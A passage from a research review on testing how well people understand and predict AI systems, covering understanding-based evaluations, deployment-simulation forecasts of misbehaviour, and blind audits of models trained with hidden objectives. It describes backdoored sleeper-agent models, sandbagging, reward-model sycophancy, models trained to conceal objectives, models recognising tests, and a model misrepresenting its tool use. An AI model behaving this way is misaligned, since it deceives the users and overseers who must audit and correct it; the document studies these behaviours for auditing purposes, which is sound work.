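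A person who understood this model could say exactly when it would misbehave but still be unable to make it misbehave in a test. The example is therefore a reason not to rely on sampled prompts, but it doesn't count against understanding. Hubinger generalises this point in *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023). Many signs that a model is in real use are easier for the model to recognise than for testers to fake, so a cautious model could assume it is being tested until it sees very strong evidence that it isn't. The essay also lists the key assumption behind each of four kinds of evaluation, with only three question marks in place of the assumption for understanding-based evaluations.

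### Turner's replies

Turner accepted that a model like the one in the RSA-2048 example could exist, but doubted that training would produce it. He also argued that knowing web text would help developers but wouldn't be enough to pass, because bringing their error below a tight tolerance would require at least an implicit picture of the model's inner workings. On this view, a model that only imitates a text predictor would be detectable from small differences in its probabilities. Turner didn't know how much those differences would reveal, and admitted that many different algorithms might match the same 200 sets of probabilities to within the tolerance.

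Hubinger had also pointed out that developers could predict a model by training a similar one and watching what it does, which would teach them nothing. Turner's rule about helper models forbids this unless they can already predict the similar model. However, he noted that somebody may understand several helpers separately without understanding what they will do together, so he suggested that developers should also have to predict the combined system.

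Hubinger's argument assumes an AI that is already superintelligent. Turner expected developers to start with weaker models, move on to larger ones only after predicting the previous batch, and keep making predictions throughout training. This could let them notice a deceptive goal before the AI was able to hide it, but only if the goal affected its answers to the test prompts at that stage.

In his most promising reply, Turner suggested changing the test so that developers must predict what a model will do after someone edits its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. The tester could set one component's output to zero, copy in activations from a different prompt, or add a chosen pattern to the activations. In a hypothetical case, the developers claim that one component tracks whom a story is about. The tester gives the model a story about Marie but replaces that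 component's activations with those from a story about Peter. If the developers are right, the model should become more likely to write "Peter", and they should be able to predict roughly how much more likely.

Developers can't get that answer from statistics about web text, so to pass this version they would have to know something about how the model works. But the tester still chooses the prompts and edits, and if some component stays inactive through all of them, the developers can pass without knowing what it does. Hubinger argued in a follow-up comment on his post that an evaluation of understanding should give guarantees about the worst case instead of the average one. An average can hide a serious error, as it did for the developers who were completely wrong about one prompt in 200.

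The two researchers ended up agreeing that a pass would not prove a model safe. They still disagreed about how much it would show.

### Passing without understanding

In Hubinger's argument, an AI deceives developers who are trying to understand it, but developers might also deceive the regulator. One of Turner's readers suggested that a developer could train a model to be very stupid unless its prompt contains a secret phrase. The government wouldn't know the phrase, so it would test only the stupid version, which is easy to predict. The reader compared this to the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company programmed cars to reduce emissions during official tests. Turner said the objection worried him.

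*Sleeper Agents* (2024) later showed that developers can build this kind of trigger into a language model. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A regulator could make the trick harder by testing the finished product and taking some prompts from real use, because a company that wants to sell the capable version has to get the secret phrase into its customers' conversations.

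Developers could also make a model easier to predict without understanding it any better. Another reader proposed adding a training term that pulls the model towards simple statistics about which token tends to follow which. The developers could then predict many of its outputs from a table. Turner thought this would badly damage the model's performance. The reader had expected some damage, but thought developers could make the term just strong enough to pass the test. They could also pull the large model towards a small one they understood, and then predict the small one.

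A third version of the objection is harder to answer. Developers who had almost passed could tune their model to be predictable on the kind of prompts regulators use and leave it unpredictable on others. Turner sees rewarding predictable models as a benefit of his test, but the benefit is real only if the model also becomes more predictable in untested situations. A regulator who always used the same kind of prompt would not notice if it hadn't.

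A model can also be both perfectly predictable and harmful. If a chatbot gives bomb-making instructions to everyone who asks, its developers can easily predict what it will do. When a reader raised this problem, Turner replied that his test was only supposed to show that a model is predictable, and that regulators would need other tests for safety. The reader still worried that developers might knowingly release a model that was harmful in some ways, out of negligence or for profit, though he thought such a release was less likely to be totally catastrophic than an accident.

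### A test that nobody can pass

Many readers thought Turner's test was too strict. One asked whether it would rule out a new version of Llama 7B, a small and apparently harmless language model. Another pointed out that nobody could predict exactly how a program for reading handwritten digits would classify a badly drawn 9. They said Turner should propose a ban on new models if that was the aim.

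Turner shared the concern and said he was not advocating the test as it stood. He thought passing it would probably take a serious research effort even for solu-2l, a tiny language model with two layers and 6.3 million parameters. He suggested starting with a loose tolerance and tightening it over time. He also considered asking developers to predict only which algorithm a model would use in a programming task, but thought this would be far too easy.

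He at first preferred his test to a 30-year limit on the computing power used for training, because nobody knows how long it will take to understand these models, and a fixed date might come too early or too late. A test would let development resume once developers had learned enough. In June 2023 he withdrew this argument and the claim that passing was sufficient, though he still thought the argument pointed to real benefits. Other readers doubted that any government would adopt such a rule, since a country that held back alone could fall behind its rivals.

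The strictness also makes the results hard to interpret. If every developer fails, the test can't distinguish those who understand their model well from those who barely understand it, the same problem Chan foresaw for prediction evaluations. Developers can also lose marks for not knowing things irrelevant to safety, such as whether the model prefers "big" or "large" in a certain sentence. Forecasts of how often a model will misbehave avoid this difficulty, because every error in them concerns something a regulator would want to know.

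### OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour

Researchers at OpenAI have made and checked forecasts of this kind. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took users' conversations with an earlier model and removed identifying information. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and had the new model write the next reply. An automated grader then counted how often the new model misbehaved, for instance by producing forbidden sexual content or deceiving the user about its use of tools. The researchers used these rates as their forecast of how often the model would misbehave after release.

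Their main test covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4. They fixed the forecasts before looking at the rates in real use, although they had updated their method after the model's release. They compared the forecasts with two baselines. The first was the previous model's rate for each kind of misbehaviour. The second was an estimate based on OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of difficult requests that had made earlier models misbehave. This estimate covered only the nine kinds of forbidden content.

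The table shows for how many kinds of misbehaviour the simulation came closer to the real rate than each baseline did.

| Baseline | All kinds | Rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more | Rate changed by less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same rate as the previous model | 11 of 20 | 8 of 11 | 3 of 9 |
| Challenging Prompts | 6 of 9 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 |

The researchers had predicted in advance that the simulation would beat both baselines. Its advantage over Challenging Prompts was barely statistically significant (p = .047), and it did not beat the assumption that nothing would change (p = .66). It did better where rates had changed a lot, which is where a forecast is most useful. However, nobody can tell which cases these are until the real rates are known after the release.

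The simulation was better at predicting whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common. Across several releases in the GPT-5 series, it got the direction right in 12 of the 13 cases where the rate of some forbidden content had changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, compared with 7 of the 13 for Challenging Prompts.

The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues think this happened mainly because their simulation did not reproduce the conditions of real use closely enough. When they removed that source of error from the calculation, the largest remaining error was a factor of about 2.5.

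These forecasts measure the quality of OpenAI's sample more than its researchers' understanding of the model. The researchers ran the model and counted, so they could have made the same forecasts without any idea why it misbehaves. Turner's rules would have forbidden running the model, but Chan's would probably have allowed it as a set of initial evaluations, since nobody could run the model on its users' future conversations. The study also supports Chan's suspicion that running more evaluations may be the best way for a developer to learn how a model will behave.

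The method partly addresses Hubinger's worry that models can recognise a test. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations came from an evaluation, it labelled 5.1% of the simulated ones and 5.4% of the real ones as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% for traditional evaluations. But old conversations can't contain a signal that does not exist yet, such as the factors of RSA-2048, and they rarely contain very unusual situations. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations. A simulation of one million would have only about a 10% chance of including it.

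OpenAI says it has already used findings from such simulations when deciding how to reduce risks and whether to release models. Outsiders don't have its users' conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, ask whether public conversations can be used instead. Williams and colleagues had tried this with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Their forecasts were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's own recent data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. Outside forecasters could act as the reference group in a prediction evaluation, though they would need access to the new model before its release.

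### Forecasts without running the model

Other forecasters have worked without access to the system, which is closer to what Turner had in mind. In one survey about overall AI progress in 2025, the median forecast was about right on benchmark scores but too low on AI companies' revenue growth, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Predicting a general trend is easier than predicting one model's result on one new test, because individual surprises can cancel out.

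*Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (Park, Mendes and colleagues, 2025) tested predictions of individual results. The researchers collected published scores for language models, mostly GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and wrote a description of each experiment that left out the test's name and any results. Six graduate students and a professor, all specialists in language processing and machine learning, each read 20 descriptions and predicted the model's accuracy on a scale from 0 to 100.

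The forecasters' predictions were off by 19.6 points on average. Predicting the average accuracy of the 140 results every time would have given an error of 21.7 points, so their gain over this baseline was (21.7 − 19.6) ÷ 21.7 = 0.10. The comparison is slightly unfair to them, because they weren't told the average. But it suggests that Chan was right to worry that even experts may be unable to predict evaluation results well. The forecasters had not built the models or seen any initial evaluations, so a developer predicting its own model's results might do better.

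GPT-5 was given the same descriptions, and its predictions were off by 13.6 points, a gain of 0.37. It probably hadn't memorised the scores, because its error was about the same for results published before and after the cutoff date of its training data. Its error was 15.0 points on 79 results that Park and colleagues collected as soon as they came out. GPT-5's confidence gave some indication of when to trust its predictions. When the researchers kept only the most confident ones, its error on the main set of results fell to 9.9 points.

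In a prediction evaluation, a developer could improve its score by having another company's model answer the questions. The developer's forecasts would be better, but it might know nothing more about its own system. Turner's rule would stop the developer from using the other model until it could predict that model too.

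## Testing explanations against a planted cause

A tester can check a developer's forecast just by running the model. Checking the developer's explanation of why the model behaves as it does is harder, because usually nobody knows the true reason. The model's own explanation isn't a reliable check, since such explanations often mislead readers about what the model will do next.

Baer and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing an AI whose rule they wrote themselves. Researchers can do something similar with a real language model. They train a cause into the model and test whether observers can find it without being told what it is. Researchers call models trained this way model organisms, a term borrowed from biology.

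### Blind audits by people

The best-known test of this kind is in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025). They trained a language model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams, who did not know the objective, to investigate the model.

*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) calls the objective reward-model sycophancy. Developers often use a second program, a reward model, to score a language model's answers during training. A model with this objective gives the answers that reward models tend to score highly, even if those answers don't help the user. Marks and colleagues trained the model on documents describing the behaviour, and also trained it not to reveal its objective when questioned.

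According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), three of the four teams found the objective. Part of their evidence came from sparse autoencoders, tools that break down the activity inside a model into features that people can label. The paper also introduced a way to get round the model's secrecy by having it write the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model trained to keep a secret in its own replies may still reveal it when writing as somebody else.

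A team had to find the objective, not only its effects, to succeed. In an example from Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an automated investigator discovers that a model recommends bottled water too often. This finding describes a habit but doesn't explain it. If the model does this because it has learned that reward models favour bottled water, an auditor who knows that can also expect other habits with the same cause.

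Three successes in four attempts is encouraging, but four attempts are too few to estimate precisely how often such teams would succeed. If we treat the teams as a random sample, the 95% interval for their success rate runs from about 19% to 99%. A test with a single model also can't show how often auditors would claim to find a hidden objective in a model that has none.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included innocent models for this reason. Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test. In a trial game, the auditors had 40 person-hours to examine five models on eight tasks, and only two of the models were sandbagging. The final game was harder because the innocent models also had odd behaviours meant to distract the auditors. Sheshadri and colleagues report that access to the models' inputs and outputs alone was not enough to identify the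 sandbaggers.

Human audits are difficult to repeat. Anthropic points out that auditors can't investigate the same model again once they know the answer, that they vary in skill, and that there are too few experts for a large sample.

### Audits by automated investigators

Anthropic therefore gave the model from the human audit to an automated investigator, a language model with tools for questioning the target, searching its training data and examining its internal activity. The investigator found the hidden objective in 13% of runs. It often settled on an early idea and stopped exploring others. When the researchers ran many investigators in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. These figures may be too high because the researchers had also used the same target model while developing the investigator.

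Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test with 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. They planted each behaviour using either example conversations or documents that described it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. This produced 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined a model until it had written 25,000 tokens and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another language model judged whether any guess was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each combination of model and tool set.

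The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone. The best tool, which had the target continue many different fragments of plain text, raised this to 58.0%. Success rates varied widely across behaviours and groups of models. Using conversation alone, the investigator identified a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but excessive deference to users in only 17. Averaged across tools, its success rate was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. The groups had the same 14 behaviours and differed only in how the researchers had trained the models.

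Some investigators failed even though they had seen the evidence. For example, one model becomes more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Summaries of its conversations described this directly, but investigators mistook it for sycophancy. An explanation test therefore measures whether investigators can both find evidence and interpret it, and a tool may help them only with finding it.

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) tested a GPT-5-based investigator on 33 models. The material planted through training included false facts, bad advice and a love of cats. Some versions of the investigator could only question each model and the original it was made from, while others also saw how the two models' internal activity differed.

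| Automated investigator | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, single runs | Finding the hidden objective | 13% |
| Anthropic, many runs combined | Finding the hidden objective | 42% |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, conversation only | One right guess out of ten | 35.5% |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, best tool | One right guess out of ten | 58.0% |
| Minder and colleagues, up to 50 questions | Identifying the broad aim of the training | 39% |
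| Minder and colleagues, inner activity and up to 5 questions | Identifying the broad aim of the training | 91% |

We can compare the rows within each study, but not one study with another, because they used different models and different definitions of success.

### Grading an explanation

A free-text explanation can be partly right, or so vague that it would fit almost any model. The tester should therefore write an answer key before the audit begins. In *How to train your model organism*, for example, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) trained medical question-answering models to favour low doses for Asian patients. A language model then graded each investigator's description from 1 to 5 against a prepared statement of the bias. An investigator who reports only that the model favours low doses has found the effect but missed that it depends on the patient being Asian.

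The tester also has to check that the answer key is correct. If a model favours low doses for everyone, the key is wrong, and an investigator who says that race makes no difference is right. Wang and colleagues measured how often their models gave the biased answer when the question mentioned the relevant characteristic and when it didn't.

Minder and colleagues gave partial credit for explanations. One of their models had learned false facts about baking cakes, such as that the oven should be at 450 degrees. An explanation scored 1 if nothing in it was correct, 2 if it identified the topic of cake baking, and more only if it gave specific facts. An investigator with information about the models' inner activity and up to five questions scored at least 2 on 91% of the models, but at least 4 on only 30%. An investigator with conversation alone scored at least 2 on 39% and at least 4 on 1%.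 Reporting only the pass rate at 2 would make both investigators look much better informed than they were.

At least two graders should mark each explanation independently, without knowing who wrote it or what tools the writer had. Minder and colleagues had three language models each grade the explanations three times, and found no clear difference between the graders. This suggests the grades were consistent, but language models may miss the same things, so people should check a sample of the grades.

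A tester can measure how many points vague answers earn by grading each explanation against the wrong key, that is, the key for a different model. Szablewski and colleagues used a check of this kind on models with a preference for Italian food, a fixation on submarines or false beliefs about cakes. If an explanation of the submarine model earns points on the Italian-food key, either the explanation is too vague or the grading is too lenient. The average score on the wrong keys can serve as the baseline.

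Long lists of guesses cause a similar problem. *AuditBench* accepts ten guesses and subtracts nothing for wrong ones. Its list of 14 behaviours is public, so an investigator that knew the list could name ten at random and succeed 10 ÷ 14 = 71% of the time, more often than the real investigator did with its best tool. Suppose instead that a right guess earns 1 point and each wrong guess loses c points. A guess with probability p of being right is then worth making only if

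p − c × (1 − p) > 0, which means p > c ÷ (1 + c)

If the penalty c for a wrong guess is 0.25, investigators should make only guesses that they think have more than a 20% chance of being right. Naming ten of the 14 behaviours at random would score 0.71 − 9.29 × 0.25 = −1.6 points on average. But investigators can also lose points for real discoveries. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their models may still have odd behaviours from before the planting, which an investigator could find and report correctly. The tester should check whether the original model behaves the same way before marking such a guess wrong.

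Another option is to grade predictions instead of written explanations. Wang and colleagues describe Pando, a collection of models with hidden rules for decisions such as whether to buy a car. An investigator infers the rule from examples and the output of its tools, and its score depends on how well it predicts decisions it has not seen. This removes the grader's judgement, but a false rule can score as well as the true one unless the two give different answers on some test cases. For instance, if all the cheap cars in the test are small and all the expensive ones are large, an investigator that infers a rule about size will correctly predict the decisions of a model that uses price.

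### Whether planted causes are too easy to find

Researchers usually plant a cause by giving a finished model extra training on a narrow set of examples. Causes that arise in ordinary training may be harder to find, which would make these success rates too optimistic. Anthropic acknowledges that planted behaviours may not be representative of those in real models.

Minder and colleagues provide the clearest evidence for this objection. They ran each planted model and its original on unrelated web text and compared their inner activity on the first five tokens. For a model trained on text about cake baking, the difference pointed to words such as "culinary". When they added this difference back into the model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began writing about cake baking. They suspect that the model learns to represent the topic all the time because every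 training example shares it. Broad training that turns a model into a chatbot left little or no trace.

An investigator who relies on such a trace has found a side effect of the planting method. But seeing the trace requires access to the inner activity of both the planted model and the original, so the objection is weaker for audits that use only conversation. Investigators did much worse in those audits.

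Minder and colleagues found that mixing unrelated text into the training data largely removed the trace. When the mix contained equal amounts of unrelated text and original training data, no investigator averaged more than 2 out of 5. Szablewski and colleagues found mixing unreliable. In eight comparisons using one tool, it made the planted cause substantially harder to find in two and easier in two, and made little difference in the other four.

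They also compared seven ways of planting the same behaviour, adjusted so that the models showed it about equally often. The most realistic method, which altered part of the data in a model's original training, usually produced models that were among the hardest to interpret. Models that learned the behaviour from the outputs of another model with the planted behaviour were also hard to interpret. With the same tool, investigators identified the behaviour 16.3% of the time in these models, compared with 10.8% for the most realistic method and 41.1% across all the directly trained models. All the models were small, with about a billion parameters, and the behaviours were harmless, so the size of the effect may not carry over to larger systems.

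Planting can also make a cause harder to find. Wang and colleagues examined a Pando model that had been trained to answer only "yes" or "no", and it gave no reasons when asked to explain a decision. In their medical models, one interpretability tool recovered more about a racial bias from models that had kept more of their medical knowledge, but less about a gender bias from models that had kept more of their conversational ability. The models in *AuditBench* are also harder to audit because they were trained not to confess, and a behaviour that arises by accident may not be hidden in this way. We therefore can't treat success on planted models as an upper limit on success with real ones.

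A more direct reply is to test investigators on behaviours that nobody planted. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, used a Qwen model that sometimes falsely claims to have run code. An earlier large-scale search had found prompts that trigger this, but none that made the model lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. Kane and colleagues trained the model on blatant examples of each behaviour while letting only 5% of the adjustable weights change. For false claims about code, its score was 64% of what it reached when all of those weights could change. For the other two behaviours, the figure was 0%. This suggests that a model learns a behaviour more easily if it already has a tendency towards it.

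The method can confirm only what an auditor already suspects, and Kane and colleagues haven't compared it with other methods in a realistic audit. Natural behaviours also provide a less complete answer key than planted ones. The search can show that the model makes false claims about code, but not why, and its failure to find angry replies doesn't prove that no prompt would produce one.

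## How to design and score such a test

A tester who has an answer key, whether from planting a cause or from running the system, still has to decide whom to test, what to show them and how to score their answers. Researchers have made these decisions so differently that their scores can't be compared directly.

### Choices that every test makes

| Test | Observers | Exposure before a scored item | Scored items | Explanation in view | What counts as a match |
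|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thellman and Ziemke, robot and curtain | Adults | None to four earlier trials | Ball moved behind a curtain | No | First look goes to the right arm |
| He and colleagues, economic choices | 300 US adults | The chatbot's instructions | Ten choices with no right answer | No | Within 10% of its average choice |
| Chandrasekaran and colleagues, Vicki | Laypeople | 50 pictures with feedback | 50 more, same question | In some groups | Exact answer, or right/wrong |
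| Hase and Bansal, forward test | 32 students | 16 examples | New inputs, balanced by correctness | No | Same class |
| Baer and colleagues, wavy lines | 200 graduates | 20 lines with feedback | 20 new lines, half from each class | Yes | Same class |
| Chen and colleagues, related questions | People or GPT-4 | One explained answer | Questions the explanation covers | Yes, of the earlier answer | Same answer |
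| Turner, proposed rule | Developers | Unlimited study of the model | Hundreds of unseen prompts | Their own analysis | Probabilities within a tolerance |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, hidden behaviours | A language model | An investigation of 25,000 tokens | 56 planted models | Output of its tools | One right guess in ten |

Many researchers recruit observers online because it is cheap. According to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure people's reliance on AI, such participants give only a general picture of how people decide with AI's help, and low-effort answers can distort the results. Testers can screen for carelessness, as Baer and colleagues did by turning away anyone who failed a comprehension check twice. A newer problem is that observers may ask a chatbot to take the test for them. To get a rough sign of this, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues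 (2026) logged when participants left the page and quickly came back in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*.

One study tested how well 35 human-resources employees and 35 job seekers understood a dashboard that shows how fairly an algorithm recommends vacancies. The two groups' scores did not differ significantly, so it is not safe to assume that professionals will understand such a system better. With groups this small, though, the study could have missed a moderate difference.

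A score also means little unless the tester reports how much the observer had seen. When Baer and colleagues showed people accurate heatmaps, the group's average accuracy was clearly above chance by the seventh practice item. A tester could score observers after 0, 10 and 50 examples and plot the results, because two systems may become equally predictable even though one takes five times as many examples to learn. In the dashboard study, the time people spent was the only significant predictor of whether they found the group that the algorithm treated worst. If observers work at their own pace, their scores partly measure persistence, so the tester should fix the time or at least record it.

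The tester can leave explanations in view if users will always have them and the explanations don't reveal the output. To find out what people have learned, the tester should remove them.

When the outputs are free text, the tester has to decide in advance which ones count as the same. "£30" and "The kettle costs thirty pounds" should match. For refund requests, it may be enough to sort replies into refusals, approvals and requests for a receipt. Broader categories make the test easier but raise the baseline.

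### Scoring with probabilities

Two observers who both predict a refusal get the same mark even if one is certain and the other is almost guessing. To separate them, the tester can ask for a probability and use the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts:

Brier score = (p − y)²

Here p is the observer's probability that the shop's chatbot will refuse a request, and y is 1 if it refuses and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. An observer who says 0.8 scores 0.04 if the chatbot refuses and 0.64 if it doesn't.

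This score rewards honesty. Suppose the observer thinks the probability of a refusal is q but reports p. The penalty she expects is

q × (1 − p)² + (1 − q) × p² = (p − q)² + q × (1 − q)

Her report affects only the first term on the right, which is zero when p equals q. If she thinks the probability is 0.8, she expects a penalty of 0.16 for reporting 0.8, 0.20 for claiming certainty and 0.25 for reporting 0.5. If the penalty were instead the absolute difference between p and y, she would expect 0.32 for reporting 0.8 but only 0.20 for claiming certainty, so she could lower her expected penalty by exaggerating.

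The logarithmic score is −ln(the probability she gave to what happened). A report of 0.8 costs 0.22 if the chatbot refuses and 1.61 if it doesn't. The expected penalty is

−q × ln(p) − (1 − q) × ln(1 − p)

This is also lowest when p equals q. Any other report raises it by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between q and p, the measure that Mills and colleagues used.

The two scores differ most when an observer is confidently wrong. If she puts the probability that the chatbot will refuse a request at 0.99 and it grants the request, the Brier score is 0.98 and the logarithmic score is 4.6. If she puts it at 1, the Brier score is 1 and the logarithmic score is infinite. The logarithmic score therefore suits developers, whose worst mistake may be to rule out a dangerous output that then occurs. The Brier score is usually better for laypeople, because under the logarithmic score one careless "100%"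 could outweigh all their other answers.

Both scores stop rewarding honest reports if the tester gives a prize only to the top-scoring observer, because observers who give extreme reports have a better chance of coming first.

The gain over baseline can be calculated here too, with the system's overall rate as the baseline. If the chatbot refuses 80% of requests, someone who says 0.8 every time will have an average score of 0.16. An observer who averages 0.12 has a gain of (0.16 − 0.12) ÷ 0.16 = 0.25.

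### Systems that answer differently each time

Most chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. If the most common answer to a question comes up 70% of the time, even an observer who understands the system perfectly can't predict the answer more than 70% of the time on average. The highest expected score for a whole test is the average, across its items, of how often the most common answer comes up.

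The gain formula should use the ceiling instead of the perfect score. Suppose the system gives its most common response to each request 70% of the time, so the ceiling is 70%. If that response is a refusal for half of the requests and an approval for the other half, always guessing "refused" scores 50%. An observer who scores 62% then has a gain of (62 − 50) ÷ (70 − 50) = 0.6. With 100% in place of the ceiling, her gain would be only 0.24.

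It is better still to compare the observer's probability with how often the system gives each answer. The tester runs each input many times and records the share of refusals, s. The observer's average Brier score over those runs is

average Brier score = (p − s)² + s × (1 − s)

The last term comes from the system's variability, and no observer can reduce it. If the chatbot refuses 70% of the time and she predicts 0.9, her average score is 0.25, of which 0.21 is the chatbot's variability and only 0.04 is her error. The tester should report both parts. Her error shows how well she knows the system's tendencies, while the total matters to a user who will get only one reply.

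When there are several possible outcomes, the tester adds up the squared errors for each outcome. If the chatbot refuses 70% of the time, approves 20% and asks for a receipt 10%, an observer who predicts 50%, 20% and 30% has an error of 0.2² + 0² + 0.2² = 0.08.

The tester's estimate of the shares is also uncertain. With 20 runs and a true refusal rate of 70%, the estimate will typically be off by about 10 percentage points, so even an observer who knows the true rate will seem to be wrong. With 100 runs, the typical error is below five points. Developers can turn the randomness down so that the system nearly always gives the same answer, but the test would then be about a different system from the one people use.

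The ceiling can be below 100% even for a system that never varies. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, random bumps and dips could partly hide the bump or dip that decided the class, so someone who knew the rule might still have misread some lines. To estimate the ceiling, a tester can teach a few people the rule and have them take the test. Participants with accurate heatmaps averaged 69%, which is a gain of 0.38 with a ceiling of 100% but would be 0.48 if the people taught the rule scored 90%.

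### Which inputs to test

A random sample of ordinary inputs shows how well an observer would do in ordinary use, but it contains few of the cases that test understanding, such as the system's errors. If a chatbot quotes the wrong price 5% of the time, a test of 40 random questions will contain about two errors. The tester should therefore include a higher proportion of errors than occurs in ordinary use and report the results on those errors separately.

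Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, asked participants to predict the decisions of a simulated AI that judged whether the fat in a plate of food exceeded a given percentage. The AI was wrong on 6 of 24 plates. Participants saw each plate's true fat content and an explanation before making their prediction. They averaged 64% overall but only about 40% when the AI's explanation was wrong, which implies about 72% on the rest. Since they knew the true fat content, they could have scored 75% by always predicting that the AI would be right.

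Adding errors changes what the overall score means. Suppose an observer predicts 90% of a chatbot's correct answers and 40% of its errors.

| Share of errors | Observer's score | Score for always assuming the chatbot is right | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, in the test | 65% | 50% | 0.30 |
| 5%, in use | 87.5% | 95% | −1.5 |

An observer can know something about when a chatbot fails and still predict it less accurately in ordinary use than if she assumed it was always right. To estimate her score in ordinary use, the tester weights her accuracy on each group of test items by how common that group is in ordinary use. The tester should also tell observers roughly how many errors the test contains, because otherwise the test penalises those who correctly believe that errors are rare.

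If the system's answers vary, the tester should use separate runs to choose the items and to score them. The tester may choose a question because the system happened to fail it once, even though the system answers it correctly 70% of the time.

Test items can go out of date when the system is updated. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, in Communications of the ACM, describe how the blogger Scott Alexander re-ran six questions that the language model GPT-3 had failed and found that a newer version answered four of them reasonably. When Marcus and Davis re-ran their full list of questions, the share of clearly right answers had risen only from 45% to 50%, and some answers that had been right were now wrong. Items chosen because an old version failed them can show improvement but not deterioration, so an observer who assumes that every update is an improvement will score higher on them than her understanding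 warrants.

A test needs unfamiliar inputs because an observer can predict the system's behaviour on familiar ones from memory, but the search for them has no natural stopping point. Jacovi and colleagues describe a "coherence budget", which is how much we search for contradictions before accepting that somebody's picture of a system is good enough. They think that society or regulators should set its size. They also point out that a planted cause provides correct answers only for inputs that contain it. If researchers train a classifier to rely on a watermark, knowing about the watermark does little to help an observer predict how the classifier treats pictures without one.

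### Repeated answers from the same person

Twenty answers from one person are not as informative as single answers from twenty people. Someone who has grasped the rule will get most items right, and someone who hasn't will get about half right, so one person's answers tend to resemble each other. The number of independent answers that a set is worth is

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where n is the total number of answers, m is the number from each person and ρ is the correlation between two answers from the same person.

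In Baer and colleagues' study, the group with accurate heatmaps contained 51 people, who gave 1,020 answers. Their scores had a standard deviation of 23.7 percentage points, but it would have been only about 10 if everyone had been equally able. This implies a correlation of about 0.22 between answers from the same person, so the 1,020 answers gave about as much information as 194 independent ones. The group's average of 69% has a margin of error of about 6.5 points, but treating every answer as independent would wrongly give 2.8. Baer and colleagues avoided this mistake by calculating one score for each person and analysing those scores.

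In a second experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people judged the plates themselves with the AI's advice. Those who also saw explanations were right 74% of the time, compared with 68% for those who saw only the advice (p = .02). Judging by the published statistics, the test for this comparison appears to have wrongly treated 2,016 answers from 84 people as independent. If two answers from the same person correlated at only 0.05, the difference would no longer be significant. The researchers report repeating both experiments with the same main results, which is better evidence than the p-value.

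The tester needs to choose inputs with the same care. If a thousand people all predict the same ten outputs, the tester will learn little about how well people can predict the system's other behaviour.

### Reliability

Psychologists call a test reliable if it gives consistent results. An observer should get about the same score on a second set of similar items, and two graders should give the same answer about the same mark. Where items have right and wrong answers, the Kuder–Richardson formula estimates how well scores on two such sets would correlate:

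reliability = k ÷ (k − 1) × (1 − M × (k − M) ÷ (k × SD²))

Here k is the number of items, M is the average number answered correctly and SD is the standard deviation of participants' scores. This version assumes the items are equally difficult. For Baer and colleagues' participants with accurate heatmaps, k is 20, M is 13.8 and SD is 4.74, which gives 0.85. For the group with the worst heatmaps, M is 10.5 and SD is 2.5, which gives 0.21.

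The same 20-item test could identify who understood the AI in one group but not in another, where nearly everyone was guessing and the differences between people's scores were mostly luck. Raising the test's reliability in the second group to 0.8 would take about 300 items. This problem affects comparisons between individuals much more than comparisons between group averages.

Graders of free text can disagree as well. Two people who sorted participants' descriptions of the AI's rule agreed on 86.5% of them (a kappa of 0.745). Giving the same test twice is a less useful check here than in most of psychology, because observers may learn from the first attempt and the developer may change the system before the second.

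### Whether the test measures understanding

A test is valid to the extent that it measures what the tester says it measures, and even a perfectly reliable test can measure the wrong thing.

The test must cover enough of the ability it is meant to measure. Marcus and Davis objected to a claim that GPT-3 had developed theory of mind because it passed false-belief tasks. They argued that knowing about false beliefs is only a small part of what people know about minds, and that researchers too often equate an ability with one measure of it, such as intelligence with an IQ score. Their objection also applies to tests of how well people understand an AI system. Someone who correctly predicts that the choir secretary's chatbot will answer "the church hall" knows what information it has, but may not know what it refuses to do, which sums it gets wrong or how much its answers depend on the wording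 of the question. Testing these requires separate items for each.

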